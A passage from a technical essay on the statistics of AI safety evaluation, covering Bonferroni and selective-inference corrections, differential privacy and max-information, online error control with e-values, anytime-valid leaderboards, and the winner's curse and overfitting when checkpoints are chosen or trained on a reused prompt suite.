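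Dividing the level by this sum, which equals exp(leakage), gives a valid threshold c. For each test, the probability that the data would produce a false alarm is at most c. Given such data, the probability that the evaluator picks that test is at most its highest selection probability. The chance of a false alarm through that test is therefore at most the product of these two bounds. Adding the products over all tests gives c × exp(leakage), which equals the level.

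The threshold is 0.05 divided by the sum of each test's highest probability of being picked across all possible results. If an evaluator picks among ten tests uniformly at random, each probability is 0.1, so the sum is 1 and the threshold stays at 0.05. If the evaluator lets the results decide half the time and picks at random otherwise, each test's highest probability is 0.55, so the sum is 5.5 and the threshold is 0.0091. If the results always decide and could lead to any of the ten tests, each test contributes 1 and the threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005, the same as Bonferroni's.

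No looser threshold is safe in general, because false alarms in the ten tests might never coincide. An evaluator who always picks whichever test gives a false alarm would then have a false-alarm rate of ten times the threshold.

Bonferroni is therefore the correction to use when the choice from a known list of tests is unrestricted. Dunnett's test and the min-p test can use a looser threshold because they take into account how false alarms overlap. Without knowledge of that overlap, an evaluator who wants a looser threshold has to restrict what the selector may learn. Blind choice from the pooled answers and data splitting both do this, and with either method the selector learns nothing about the chance result of the final test.

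### Long chains of choices and hypotheses in words

Evaluators seldom make just one choice. After noticing the invoices, they decide which prompts count as invoice fraud, whether a disclaimer makes an answer harmless and where to set the severity cut-off, looking at the results after each step. Esposito and colleagues show that the leakages of successive choices add, so the correction factors multiply. Twenty successive choices among ten options can require a correction factor of 10²⁰, or 66 bits of leakage, which lowers the significance threshold to 5 × 10⁻²². A permutation test would need 2 × 10²¹ reshuffles to reach that threshold. Even with an exact formula, harmful fraud answers would have to rise from 20 to roughly 120 out of 400 before the evaluator could raise an alarm.

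A hypothesis phrased freely in words is harder to correct for, because it isn't chosen from a short list. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word sequences, and although most are nonsense, nobody can list the sensible ones.

These are worst-case figures. Evaluators make many of their choices for reasons unrelated to the results, so their true leakage is probably far lower. But calculating it would require knowing what the same person would have chosen after reading each dataset the models might have produced.

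Choosing which data to collect can distort p-values as much as choosing which test to run. *Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy* (Neel and Roth, 2018) describes an experiment in which an algorithm chose among five options over 500 rounds, favouring those that seemed to give higher rewards. Neel and Roth then tested whether one coefficient of the most-used option was zero, which it truly was. Over 1,000 repetitions, 76% of the p-values were below 0.05. A red-teamer who keeps following up whichever attack seems to be working collects data in much the same way.

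An evaluator can use a smaller correction by restricting what they are told about the outputs instead of which hypotheses they may test. Suppose one colleague reads every transcript but may tell the evaluator only which of the five categories looks worst. The evaluator, who has seen no outputs, can then devise any test, however complex, and run it at a threshold of 0.05/5, or 0.01. Esposito and colleagues prove that further processing of a message can't increase its leakage, so the correction depends only on the number of possible messages. If the colleague also sends one of 100 topic labels agreed in advance, such as "forged documents", there are 500 possible messages and the threshold is 0.0001. This follows from a union bound and needs no assumption about the distribution of the data. Dwork and colleagues developed the argument for test data that analysts consult repeatedly, and others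 have since applied it to competition leaderboards.

### Choosing from noisy results

The message can also be made noisy instead of short. Computer scientists devised differential privacy to protect people whose records are in a database. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one record changes the probability of every possible output by a factor of at most e^ε. Here a record is one prompt with both models' answers. The usual way to meet the condition is to add random noise to each published number, in proportion to how much a single record could change it. The evaluator may then do anything with the noisy numbers but may not read the transcripts, and so could not have made the observation about invoices.

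If the records are independent, Dwork and colleagues show that the correction factor for n records is at most

2^k = exp(ε²n/2 + ε√(n ln(2/β)/2)).

The formula doesn't depend on the number of tests on the menu, so the correction is the same for ten tests as for ten billion. Neel and Roth point out that the factor stays constant as the data grow if ε is on the order of 1/√n. For the 2,000 prompts in the running example, 1/√n is about 0.022. With ε set to that value and a slack of 0.01, the factor is 8.4 and the threshold is 0.0048.

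The noise is too large to be practical, though that threshold seems workable. One prompt can change the gap in its category by up to two harmful answers, so the noise needs a scale of 2/ε, or 89 answers, while doubling the fraud rate adds only about 20. An evaluator who picks the category with the largest noisy gap finds fraud about 24% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. With five categories to choose from, a Bonferroni correction has a looser threshold and needs no noise.

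Zrnic and Jordan (2020), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, match the noise to the standard error of each estimate, which is less wasteful. To pick the largest of m effects, the evaluator adds noise of scale 2z/η standard errors to each, where z is the normal cut-off for a two-sided test at level αδ/m, and then tests the selected effect at level α(1 − δ)e^(−η). The evaluator chooses δ and η, and a smaller η means more noise but a milder correction. With 100 independent effects, α = 0.05, η = 1 and δ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.0092, compared with 0.0005 for Bonferroni.

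The noise then has a scale of 7.3 standard errors. By Zrnic and Jordan's sufficient condition, a lead of 91 standard errors is enough to pick the true leader 90% of the time. With 400 prompts per category, doubling the fraud rate gives a lead of about three standard errors. Reaching 91 would take some 315,000 prompts per category, and calculating the requirement directly still gives about 100,000. Bonferroni across 100 tests would detect the same doubling 95% of the time with about 1,350 prompts per category.

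Noisy selection makes more sense for estimating an effect that clearly stands out from the rest. In the same example, the confidence interval for the winner extends 2.6 standard errors each way, compared with 3.5 under Bonferroni. In Zrnic and Jordan's regression simulations, noisy selection also chose better predictors than data splitting when the two methods' intervals were about equally wide.

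The formal guarantees are often much too pessimistic. In *A Leakage Bound for Confidence Sets after Black-Box Selection*, Banerjee (2026) simulated 50 quantities whose true values were all zero, with 400 observations of each, and computed an ordinary 95% interval for the one with the highest average. The interval contained zero 28% of the time. When noise of five standard errors was added to the averages used for selection, coverage rose to 93%. With ten standard errors it was 95%, the same as with data splitting. Banerjee's bound adds a leakage term to the error rate instead of multiplying it. With noise of five standard errors, the bound allows the interval to miss zero up to 75% of the time, but it missed 7% of the time in the simulation.

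Banerjee does not intend the bound to be sharp in this example, but an evaluator who relies on the simulated rate instead loses the guarantee. Either way, adding five standard errors of noise to each category's gap would reduce the evaluator's chance of correctly identifying a doubled fraud rate as the worst change from 94% to about 38%.

Neel and Roth found a similar gap between theory and practice. When ε was set according to their theory, the data-gathering algorithm performed well only in very long runs. At ε = 400, which gives no meaningful guarantee, the average bias still fell from 0.011 to 0.0015.

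### Why p-values are harder to protect than averages

Much of the theory of differential privacy and data reuse concerns quantities that a single record can barely change. For example, replacing one answer among 400 changes a harmful-response rate by at most 0.0025. If a differentially private procedure chooses such a quantity, the value computed from the data will probably be close to the true value.

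A p-value can't depend only slightly on every record. Rogers and colleagues prove that for any test, there are datasets in which replacing one record moves the p-value by at least 0.37/√n, which is 0.0185 for 400 records. This is because a quantity that depends only slightly on each of many independent records must cluster tightly around its average, whereas a p-value under the null is spread evenly between 0 and 1. When Rogers and colleagues put the minimum sensitivity into the standard theorem, the error bound exceeded 1, which is no restriction on a number between 0 and 1. Max-information avoids the problem because it limits the probability of any event, including a false alarm, and doesn't require the p-value to be stable.

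When evaluators make many private choices in a row, the values of ε add up under the strict definition of privacy. A relaxed version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, allows a small additional probability δ in the comparison, and the total then grows only with the square root of the number of choices. Rogers and colleagues extend the max-information bound to this version, so the same correction covers roughly the square of the number of tests it covers under the strict definition. Their bound requires independent records, and they construct a counterexample showing that it can fail without independence.

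The construction combines two procedures, each harmless by itself. The data are a million yes/no answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. An error-correcting code is a collection of answer strings that all differ from one another in many places. The first procedure publishes a summary of about 6,400 bits, which identifies a code containing the real string. The second takes a code, finds the member nearest to the data and publishes it if the distance, plus some noise, is small. For any code fixed in advance, random data almost never lie near a member, so the second procedure almost always publishes nothing, and its output carries at most one bit of information (with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01). Given the code from the first procedure, however, the distance is zero, and the second publishes all million answers with 99% probability, which lets an analyst fit a test to any chance pattern in them.

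This case is unlikely to arise by accident, but it means that evaluators can't simply multiply the correction factors of separate steps. The bound still holds if the relaxed private step comes first and steps with limited max-information follow, because the records are still independent when the private step runs. Procedures that meet the strict definition of privacy can be combined with short summaries in any order.

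### Testing the idea on fresh outputs

For the invoices, a much simpler solution is to write down the new test, including the prompts, the scoring rule and the threshold, and then generate fresh outputs to run it on. As with data splitting, the outputs used for the test played no part in choosing it, so the evaluator can test at the full 5% level, however vague the original hunch was. Both models need fresh outputs, because the stored baseline answers also helped to make checkpoint 12 look odd.

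Suppose 40 of the 400 fraud prompts involve invoices. If each model answers each of them ten times, the test uses 800 new answers. For a claim about these 40 prompts, it detects a doubling of the harmful-response rate from 5% to 10% at least 85% of the time, which matches a planned test on 400 prompts. An evaluator with three ideas can write down all three and test each at 0.0167, an ordinary Bonferroni correction for three possible tests instead of 10²⁰.

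New answers to old prompts support a claim only about those prompts. The evaluator also needs new prompts to claim that checkpoint 12 is more willing to help with forged invoices in general. These can be drawn from the same source as the originals or written by someone who hasn't tried them on either model. For this broader claim, many prompts with one answer each are more useful than a few prompts with many answers.

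## Testing checkpoints one after another as they arrive

A Bonferroni correction requires the total number of checkpoints, but an evaluator who tests each checkpoint as soon as training saves it has to decide without knowing whether there will be 20 or 200. Dividing 5% by the number of checkpoints so far would give significance levels of 0.05, 0.025, 0.0167 and so on. With separate baselines, the chance of at least one false alarm would then reach about 17% by checkpoint 20. The evaluator could instead recompute the correction for all past checkpoints whenever a new one arrives, but this can reverse earlier verdicts. A p-value of 0.01 at checkpoint 1 would count as an alarm until checkpoint 6 arrived, and the developer might have acted on it by then.

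### Fixing the error budget in advance

The union bound also covers an endless series of tests, as long as their levels add up to no more than 5%. Statisticians call this alpha spending. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the evaluator can test checkpoint j at the level

αⱼ = 6 × 0.05/(π²j²).

The table shows what this means for the fraud category, where the baseline gave 20 harmful answers out of 400. The last column gives the chance of an alarm if the true rate has doubled from 5% to 10%.

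| Checkpoint | Level | Harmful answers needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 34 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 44 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.00030 | 47 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.00008 | 51 | 13% |
| Any of 20 planned in advance | 0.0025 | 42 | 45% |

Compared with an equal split among 20 checkpoints, the first three get a higher level and all later ones get a lower level. The first 20 checkpoints use 97% of the budget. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) calls the power of such schedules unconvincing for this reason. As with Bonferroni, the guarantee still holds with a shared baseline.

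Other schedules lose power more slowly. If the levels fall in proportion to 1/j^1.6, the first checkpoint gets 0.022 and the twentieth gets 0.00018, more than twice its level under the previous schedule. The evaluator can also reserve part of the budget for the release candidate, say 2%, leaving 3% for all earlier checkpoints. The test of the release candidate would then detect a doubled fraud rate about 74% of the time, however many checkpoints came first. This works only if someone names the candidate before the suite runs on it.

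### Budgets that alarms replenish

Evaluators who accept control of the false discovery rate can recover some of the error budget. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews procedures that do this when hypotheses arrive one at a time. Each test uses part of the budget, and each alarm adds to it. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, so each new alarm increases the number of false alarms allowed.

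One such procedure, LORD++, starts with a budget w₀ below 5% and spends it according to a fixed schedule. The first alarm adds 5% minus w₀, and every later alarm adds 5%. The procedure spends each addition following the same schedule, starting from the next test. Suppose w₀ is 2.5%, the procedure uses the 1/j² schedule above, and checkpoints 7 and 15 triggered alarms. Checkpoint 16 then gets a level of 0.031, where alpha spending would give it 0.00012. By checkpoint 20 the level has fallen to 0.0013.

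In a run without alarms, nothing replenishes the budget. At checkpoint 20 the level would be 0.00004, half of what alpha spending allows. The first bad checkpoint after a long clean stretch is therefore the hardest to catch, and it is probably the most important to a safety evaluator. An evaluator could also earn budget by testing a model already known to be unsafe, which would loosen the later tests without adding information about the new checkpoints.

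Robertson and colleagues simulated 1,000 independent tests. Alpha spending found fewer than 20% of the real effects, however common those effects were. LORD++ found substantially more unless real effects were very rare, though fewer than Benjamini–Hochberg, which can only be applied once all the results are in. Without correction, the false discovery rate reached 65% when 1% of the tests had real effects. Twenty checkpoints compared with one baseline form a short series of strongly correlated tests. When a series is short or its tests are strongly correlated, Robertson and colleagues suggest limiting the probability that the proportion of false alarms among the discoveries ever exceeds some ceiling, because that proportion can be far from its average.

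The simulated tests were independent, as the standard proof for LORD++ requires, but tests that share a stored baseline are not. If one checkpoint triggers a false alarm at the 5% level, an equally safe next checkpoint has about a 24% chance of triggering another, and LORD++ would relax the threshold right after the first false alarm. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the proof to positive dependence among nearby tests, but a stored baseline links checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 20 as closely as to checkpoint 2.

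A simpler procedure, LOND, multiplies each scheduled level by one plus the number of alarms so far. It remains valid under positive dependence, which covers the case of one fixed statistic and a shared baseline. That condition may not hold if the evaluator changes the statistic or the scoring rule between checkpoints. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, list reuse of a dataset first among the sources of unknown dependence. A version called r-LOND is valid under any dependence because it divides the level for test j by roughly 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j, which is 3.6 at the twentieth checkpoint. Xu and Ramdas avoid this division by replacing p-values with e-values.

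### Evidence that can be checked at any time

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the probability that the e-value is c or more is at most 1/c, since otherwise its expected value would exceed 1. If we raise an alarm whenever the e-value is 20 or more, the false-alarm probability is therefore at most 5%.

One way to build an e-value is to track the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the checkpoint is less safe than the baseline. The evaluator goes through the prompts in random order, and the gambler stakes a fraction λ of their current wealth, between 0 and 1, on each one. If only the checkpoint's answer is harmful, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ. If only the baseline's answer is harmful, it is multiplied by 1 − λ. Otherwise it stays the same. If the checkpoint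 is no less safe than the baseline, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never rises above 1.

Suppose λ is 1/3 and the two ratings differ on 30 prompts. If the checkpoint gave the harmful answer on 20 of them, the final wealth is (4/3)²⁰ × (2/3)¹⁰, or 5.5. The permutation test would raise an alarm here, but the e-value is well below 20. With 22 of the 30, the wealth is 21.9, which is enough to raise an alarm.

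In return, the evaluator can look after every prompt. This follows from Ville's inequality, which Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) set out in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*. If the null is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. If a gambler who planned to stop at 20 got there more than 5% of the time, their expected wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair or unfavourable game. Statisticians call a running total with this property an e-process. In the example, eleven harmful answers in a row from the checkpoint alone would bring the wealth to 23.7, and the evaluator could stop there. An ordinary p-value does not allow this, because each look is another chance for it to fall below 5%.

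When a suite is reused, the prompts have to be in random order, because a checkpoint might be worse on the first hundred prompts and better on the rest. The evaluator has already seen the stored baseline answers and must not use them to set the stakes, because betting heavily on the prompts that the baseline refused would make almost any checkpoint look unsafe.

Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm across every look at one checkpoint, but each new checkpoint has its own null hypothesis. To limit that chance across checkpoints too, the evaluator can raise an alarm when checkpoint j's wealth reaches 1/αⱼ. This threshold is 33 for the first checkpoint and about 13,160 for the twentieth, compared with 400 for each of 20 planned checkpoints. By the union bound, the chance of any false alarm, at any checkpoint and any look, is then at most 5%.

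These thresholds are easier to reach than they look because wealth grows by multiplication. If the fraud rate has doubled and the gambler uses the best stake, typical wealth reaches 20 after about 330 prompts, 400 after about 660, and 13,160 after about 1,040.

### Averaging and multiplying e-values

Suppose the evaluator scores one checkpoint's outputs in the five ways on Menu B and gets e-values of 60, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The largest of five e-values is generally not an e-value, so the 60 alone doesn't justify an alarm. For example, suppose each e-value is 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, and no two are ever 20 in the same run. Each has an expected value of 1, but the largest is 20 in 25% of runs, so its expected value is 5.

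Averaging the five e-values is valid because each has an expected value of at most 1, so their average does too, however strongly the scores depend on one another. Here the average is 12.8, below the threshold of 20, so there is no alarm. A Bonferroni correction would require at least one e-value of 100 or more, which always brings the average to at least 20. Averaging therefore raises every alarm that Bonferroni would, and some that it would not, such as when all five e-values are 25. The weights may also be unequal if the evaluator sets them in advance. With 40% on the first score and 15% on each of the others, the average would be 24.6, above the threshold.

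Multiplying the five e-values gives 30, which would also raise an alarm, but this is invalid because all five come from the same outputs. Suppose an e-value is 5 with probability 20% and 0 otherwise, so it never reaches 20. If two scorings always agree, both produce this e-value, and their product is 25 in 20% of runs because multiplying them counts the same luck twice.

E-values can be multiplied when each new one has an expected value of at most 1 given everything seen before, which in practice requires new data. If the first e-values average 12.8, the evaluator can generate fresh outputs from both models, bet only on the score that looked worst, and multiply the new e-value by 12.8. A new e-value of 2 would give 25.6, a valid alarm for a claim about these prompts. The result is valid even if the evaluator collected more data because the first result was suggestive. But e-values for different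 checkpoints that share the stored baseline answers can only be averaged.

e-LOND, the procedure of Xu and Ramdas, uses the same levels as LOND and raises an alarm when an e-value reaches 1 divided by the level. The proof is short. Take a checkpoint j that is no less safe than the baseline, and let R be the number of alarms before it. Its level is αγⱼ(R + 1), where γⱼ is its share of the schedule. An alarm at j requires level × e-value to be at least 1, and it brings the total number of alarms to at least R + 1. The checkpoint therefore adds at most

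level × e-value/(R + 1) = αγⱼ × e-value

to the share of false alarms. The expected value of this is at most αγⱼ, and the sum over all checkpoints is at most α. Nothing in the argument concerns how the e-values depend on each other. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, prove a similar result for a batch of tests that the evaluator runs together, and *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) adapts e-LOND to experiments that keep adding new treatments.

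In Xu and Ramdas's two sets of simulations, e-LOND made more true discoveries than r-LOND. On real drug-screening data it made the fewest of the methods they compared, because the e-values they built for that problem rarely reached the threshold, and they had to randomise the thresholds to fix this. Converting p-values into e-values also loses power. One standard conversion, 1/(2√p), turns a p-value of 0.001 into an e-value of about 16, and reaching an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of 0.000625 or less. Xu and Ramdas recommend r-LOND when only p-values are available.

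### Leaderboards that people watch while the evaluation runs

In *Rank Confidence Sequences* (September 2026), Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking at 200 evenly spaced points. The conventional method applied Holm's procedure to all 30 directed comparisons at each look. Over 5,000 repetitions, it wrongly ranked one model above another at some point in 30% of runs with an exact test and 51% with a normal approximation. With one planned look, the error rates were only 3.3% and 3.6%, so the repeated looks caused the increase. When the models differed slightly, with some gaps of 0.4 percentage points, the error rates over 200 looks were 4.6% and 11.7%.

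Their own method erred in 1.6% of runs with six tied models. For each pair of models and each direction, it tracks a gambler's wealth like the one above, averaged over five stakes from 0.03 to 0.5 because nobody knows the best stake beforehand. It also lists every possible ordering of the models, including ties. For each ordering, it averages the wealth of all the bets that should fail if that ordering is correct, and it discards the ordering when the average reaches 20. It must average these bets because all the models answer the same questions. The method reports one model as better than another only when every remaining ordering ranks it higher.

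Khosravi and Huo also applied a faster version of the method to stored results for 395 models on six public benchmarks, revealing each benchmark's questions in 50 random orders. Halfway through, the method had established between 26% and 86% of the true pairwise differences, depending on the benchmark. By the end it had established at least 95% on every benchmark, and none of the 300 runs produced a false ranking. To identify the top three models, it needed 6.2% of the full evaluation on MMLU and between 15% and 47% on the other benchmarks.

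Early in the evaluation, conventional methods with one planned look established more of the differences. A quarter of the way through TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Holm's procedure had established 35% of them and the new method 19%. The very high figures at the end depend on defining the true ranking as the one that the stored answers give on the full benchmark. Under that definition, the guarantee covers only the risk of stopping early. Khosravi and Huo also prove a version of the guarantee for questions drawn at random from a wider pool, which is closer to what a release decision needs.

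Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, measure how much models' answers vary by chance by running the whole benchmark repeatedly. They ran ten open models 20 times each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over all 20 runs in 9 cases, always among the same three closely matched models. Their method, BB-EDGE, established an order for 41 of the 45 pairs of models after two runs.

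BB-EDGE applies a version of Holm's procedure to e-values. It starts from a threshold of 20 and, for every e-value below 20, adds the difference between 20 and that e-value. For the five scores above, the threshold would be 20 + 18 + 19 + 19.5 + 19.5 = 96, compared with Bonferroni's 100, so the e-value of 60 would still be too small to identify the first score as the one that changed.

The guarantee requires the runs to be independent, and Gao and colleagues warn that nobody can verify this from the table of scores. Different random seeds do not make runs independent if the runs share cached answers or hidden state at the model's provider. Their simulations also confirm the danger of checking results partway through a fixed benchmark. An existing method that treats questions as a random stream raised too many false alarms when models were better on some questions and worse on others.

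Neither method can take in new checkpoints without adjustment. Khosravi and Huo require a fixed set of models because a new model changes the list of possible orderings. They suggest splitting the error budget in advance among future models, which again means using a schedule like αⱼ.

Some evaluators instead stop early once an estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this, by default when a 97% Bayesian interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. In nine test settings, the tool cut between 57% and 97% of the planned trials and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average. This is useful for measuring a capability, but it doesn't control false alarms across checkpoints, and an interval 5 points wide is too coarse to separate a harmful-response rate of 5% from one of 7%.

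### Choosing the significance level afterwards

An evaluator may also be tempted to choose the significance level after seeing the result. Koning (2025), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, gives the example of an analyst who reports significance at the 1% level if the p-value is 0.01 or less, and otherwise tests at 5%. If the null is true, the analyst still raises a false alarm only 5% of the time overall. But the analyst uses the 1% level only when the test rejects, so the false-alarm rate in those cases is 100%, or 100 times the stated level. In the other cases it is about 4%, or 0.81 times the stated level of 5%. The average of these two ratios, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 1.8.

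Koning proposes requiring this average to be at most 1, however the analyst chooses the level. No useful test could meet the stricter requirement that the ratio be at most 1 in every case. A p-value meets the requirement on the average exactly when its reciprocal is an e-value. An evaluator who planned a single score and got an e-value of 60 can therefore report an alarm at the 1.7% level (1/60) without naming that level beforehand.

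The evaluator can choose the level after seeing the data, but not the statistic. With five scores, the evaluator has to start from their average, 12.8, which supports an alarm at the 7.8% level. Someone who decides afterwards that a safety check should tolerate a 10% false-alarm rate can act on that result. The guarantee is an average over many evaluations, so it doesn't mean that this alarm has a 7.8% chance of being false.

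### The cost in power

Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, compare tests of whether a normal mean is zero, using 100 observations and a true mean of 0.3 standard deviations. An ordinary z-test detects the difference 91% of the time. The standard sequential test, based on an e-process, detects it 79% of the time even when it uses the true effect size, and 47% of the time when the size has to be estimated from the data. The loss is similar in the running example. If the fraud rate has doubled, a gambler with the best stake reaches a wealth of 20 at some point in the 400 prompts roughly 70% of the time, whereas a planned test at the end detects the increase 85% of the time.

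The title of their paper refers to a way to avoid this loss when the evaluator can fix a maximum sample size. The evaluator plans an ordinary test and, as the data arrive, tracks the probability that it will end in an alarm if the null is true, given the data so far. This probability starts at 5% and ends at 1 if the ordinary test raises an alarm and at 0 if it doesn't. However, it rarely reaches 1 early. In one of their illustrations, it passed 99.9% after 77 of the 100 observations, but the evaluator still couldn't raise a formal alarm until the last one.

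Koning and van Meer show that an evaluator can stop a test partway and use its current probability of ending in a false alarm as the level of a new test. Suppose z is 1.5 after 200 of the 400 fraud prompts. If the checkpoint and the baseline are equally safe, the planned test has about a 20% chance of ending in an alarm. The evaluator can drop the other 200 prompts, design a different test based on the first half's results, and run it on fresh outputs at the 20% level. The false-alarm rate, averaged over all possible first-half results, remains 5%.

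## Reusing the suite when later checkpoints respond to earlier results

Once developers use the suite's results to decide what to train next or which checkpoint to release, the main error is a missed alarm, where an unsafe checkpoint passes. Developers keep the checkpoints that look safe and retrain or drop the ones that look bad, so a checkpoint that looked safe only by chance tends to survive.

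### The best-looking of twenty checkpoints

Suppose the baseline gave 20 harmful answers to the 400 fraud prompts, as before, but all 20 later checkpoints have a true harmful-response rate of 8%. The developer tests each of them on 400 prompts, with independent errors, and releases the one with the lowest rate. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.08 × 0.92/400), or 1.36 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent normal values is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean, so the best-looking checkpoint shows

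8% − 1.87 × 1.36 = 5.5%,

or about 22 harmful answers. On new prompts, its rate would go back to 8%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

An alarm triggers at 32 or more harmful answers. A single checkpoint with a true harmful-answer rate of 8% triggers one about 53% of the time, but the best of 20 such checkpoints triggers one only if all 20 do, which happens less than once in 100,000 runs. In about 23% of runs, that best checkpoint looks at least as safe as the baseline. A developer who stops at the first checkpoint to pass needs about two attempts on average.

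The Bonferroni correction for 20 checkpoints makes this worse by raising the threshold to 42 harmful answers, which a checkpoint with a true rate of 8% reaches only about 4% of the time. To guard against missed alarms, the evaluator has to reverse the null hypothesis. If 8% is unacceptable, the null becomes "this checkpoint's rate is 8% or more", and the evaluator needs evidence against it to clear the checkpoint. One planned test at the 5% level then requires 22 or fewer harmful answers. The best of 20 checkpoints meets that limit in about half of all runs, even though none of them is acceptable. Bonferroni now helps, because it lowers the limit to 17 and so keeps the chance of wrongly clearing any of the 20 checkpoints to 5% or less.

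Picking the checkpoint with the lowest observed rate is still sensible when the checkpoints really differ. If their true rates varied around 8% with a standard deviation of 1.36 points, the same as the noise, the selected checkpoint would have an observed rate of 4.4% on average and a true rate of about 6.2%. It would be safer than the average checkpoint, but less safe than its observed rate suggests. Correlation between the checkpoints' errors also reduces the selection bias. With a correlation of 0.5, the selected checkpoint in the original example would have an observed rate of about 6.2% instead of 5.5%.

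### When training learns the prompts

Training on the results can distort the measured failure rate more than selection can. In the earlier example, the developers trained checkpoint 8 to refuse the fraud prompts that checkpoint 7 had failed on. Suppose checkpoint 7 always failed on the same 32 of the 400 prompts and would fail on 8% of all fraud requests. In the worst case, checkpoint 8 refuses all 32 and otherwise behaves as before. Its measured rate is then zero but its true rate is still about 8%, and sampling more answers to the same prompts would not reveal the difference. The measured rate would also be zero in the best case, where checkpoint 8 has learned to refuse fraud requests in general.

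Testing on new prompts can distinguish the two cases, but not easily. In the worst case, 400 new prompts would produce about 32 harmful answers, which is just enough to trigger an alarm if the baseline's rate is 5%. A clean test of this size would therefore miss the problem about half the time.

Checkpoint 8 is safer on the 400 prompts themselves. Reusing the suite causes problems only for claims about the wider pool of requests.

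### The cost of adaptive questions

Each evaluation can be treated as a question about the wider pool, such as how often this checkpoint would give a harmful answer. If someone fixes all k questions before anyone sees the prompts, a standard inequality and the union bound give a margin of error that covers every answer at once with 95% probability:

ε = √(ln(2k/0.05)/(2n)).

For n = 2,000 prompts, the margin is 4.1 percentage points for 20 questions and 6.6 points for a million, so it grows slowly with the number of questions.

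Reusing a suite causes much larger errors when each checkpoint can depend on earlier results. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score above average, and combines them by majority vote. On 2,000 yes/no questions, combining the better-scoring half of 200 random submissions gives a score of about 57%, and combining the better-scoring half of 2,000 gives about 71%, although the true accuracy is 50% in both cases. A safety team could unintentionally do something similar by trying hundreds of small training changes that have no real effect and keeping every change that seemed to lower the harmful-response rate.

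According to *The Generic Holdout*, a dataset of n items can support exponentially many questions in n if they are fixed in advance, but only linearly many if they are adaptive and the analyst gets plain answers. More sophisticated methods raise this to quadratically many, so an evaluation suite needs twice as many prompts to support four times as many questions. Other researchers have proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can do better against an adversary who knows the true distribution.

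The best-known of these methods is the reusable holdout, from the same 2015 paper in which Dwork and colleagues introduced max-information. For a safety suite, developers would get one set of prompts to study as they like, and the evaluator would keep a second set, the holdout, hidden. For each new checkpoint, an algorithm called Thresholdout compares the harmful-response rates on the two sets. If the rates are close, it reports only that they are close, which reveals a single bit about the holdout. If they differ, the developers have overfitted to their own prompts, and the algorithm releases the holdout rate with calibrated noise added. A holdout of n prompts can validate a number of results exponential in n, as long as the developers overfit no more than about n² times. Only the comparisons that detect overfitting use up much of the holdout, so a team that rarely overfits can keep using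 it for a long time.

### Reporting only clear improvements

A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far, so Blum and Hardt's Ladder stores the best published error rate and compares each new submission's rate with it. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it publishes the old best rate again, so the submitter learns only that there was no clear improvement.

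The proof limits how many different histories of results a submitter could see. With a step of one percentage point, a published harmful-response rate that starts at 8% can improve at most eight times, however many checkpoints the developer submits, so the whole history is a short list of when the improvements came and how large they were. Each possible history leads to one possible next submission, and a union bound over all these submissions limits the error in the published rates. With the best step size, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) after k submissions. When a leaderboard publishes every score, as the competition host Kaggle did with limited precision, the worst-case error grows with √k.

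Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its step size automatically. Under their attack, a Kaggle-style leaderboard quickly lost accuracy, while the Ladder's estimates had only a small bias. On real submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality competition, which had seen little overfitting, the two leaderboards were very similar, and the differences were not statistically significant.

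The Ladder has two drawbacks for safety screening. First, it hides deterioration, because a checkpoint with a rate of 20% gets the same response as one that narrowly fails to improve. An evaluator who uses it to limit feedback therefore needs a separate way to stop dangerous checkpoints, and each stop reveals something about the hidden prompts. Second, the protection weakens if several teams each have their own Ladder on the same suite and share what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a bound in which the data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

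### Several criteria, many ways to be best

Safety evaluators usually have several scores. Menu A has five, and people disagree about how much each should count. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that allowing different weightings can undo the Ladder's protection. In their setting, each model has an error rate on each of d criteria, users can ask for any weighted average, and the leaderboard reports the best value so far under that weighting.

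Allouah and Duchi give an example with two criteria and three models, whose error rates are (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). Under equal weights, the second model beats the first, 0.4 to 0.5. If only the second criterion counts, the third model beats both. Each new model is the best under some weighting, so each one changes the leaderboard and gives the developer new information. They define frontier capacity as the largest number of models that can become best in turn, each by a fixed margin under some permitted weighting. With one criterion, this number is small because a single error rate can fall by that margin only a limited number of times. If users may choose any weights, it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, d.

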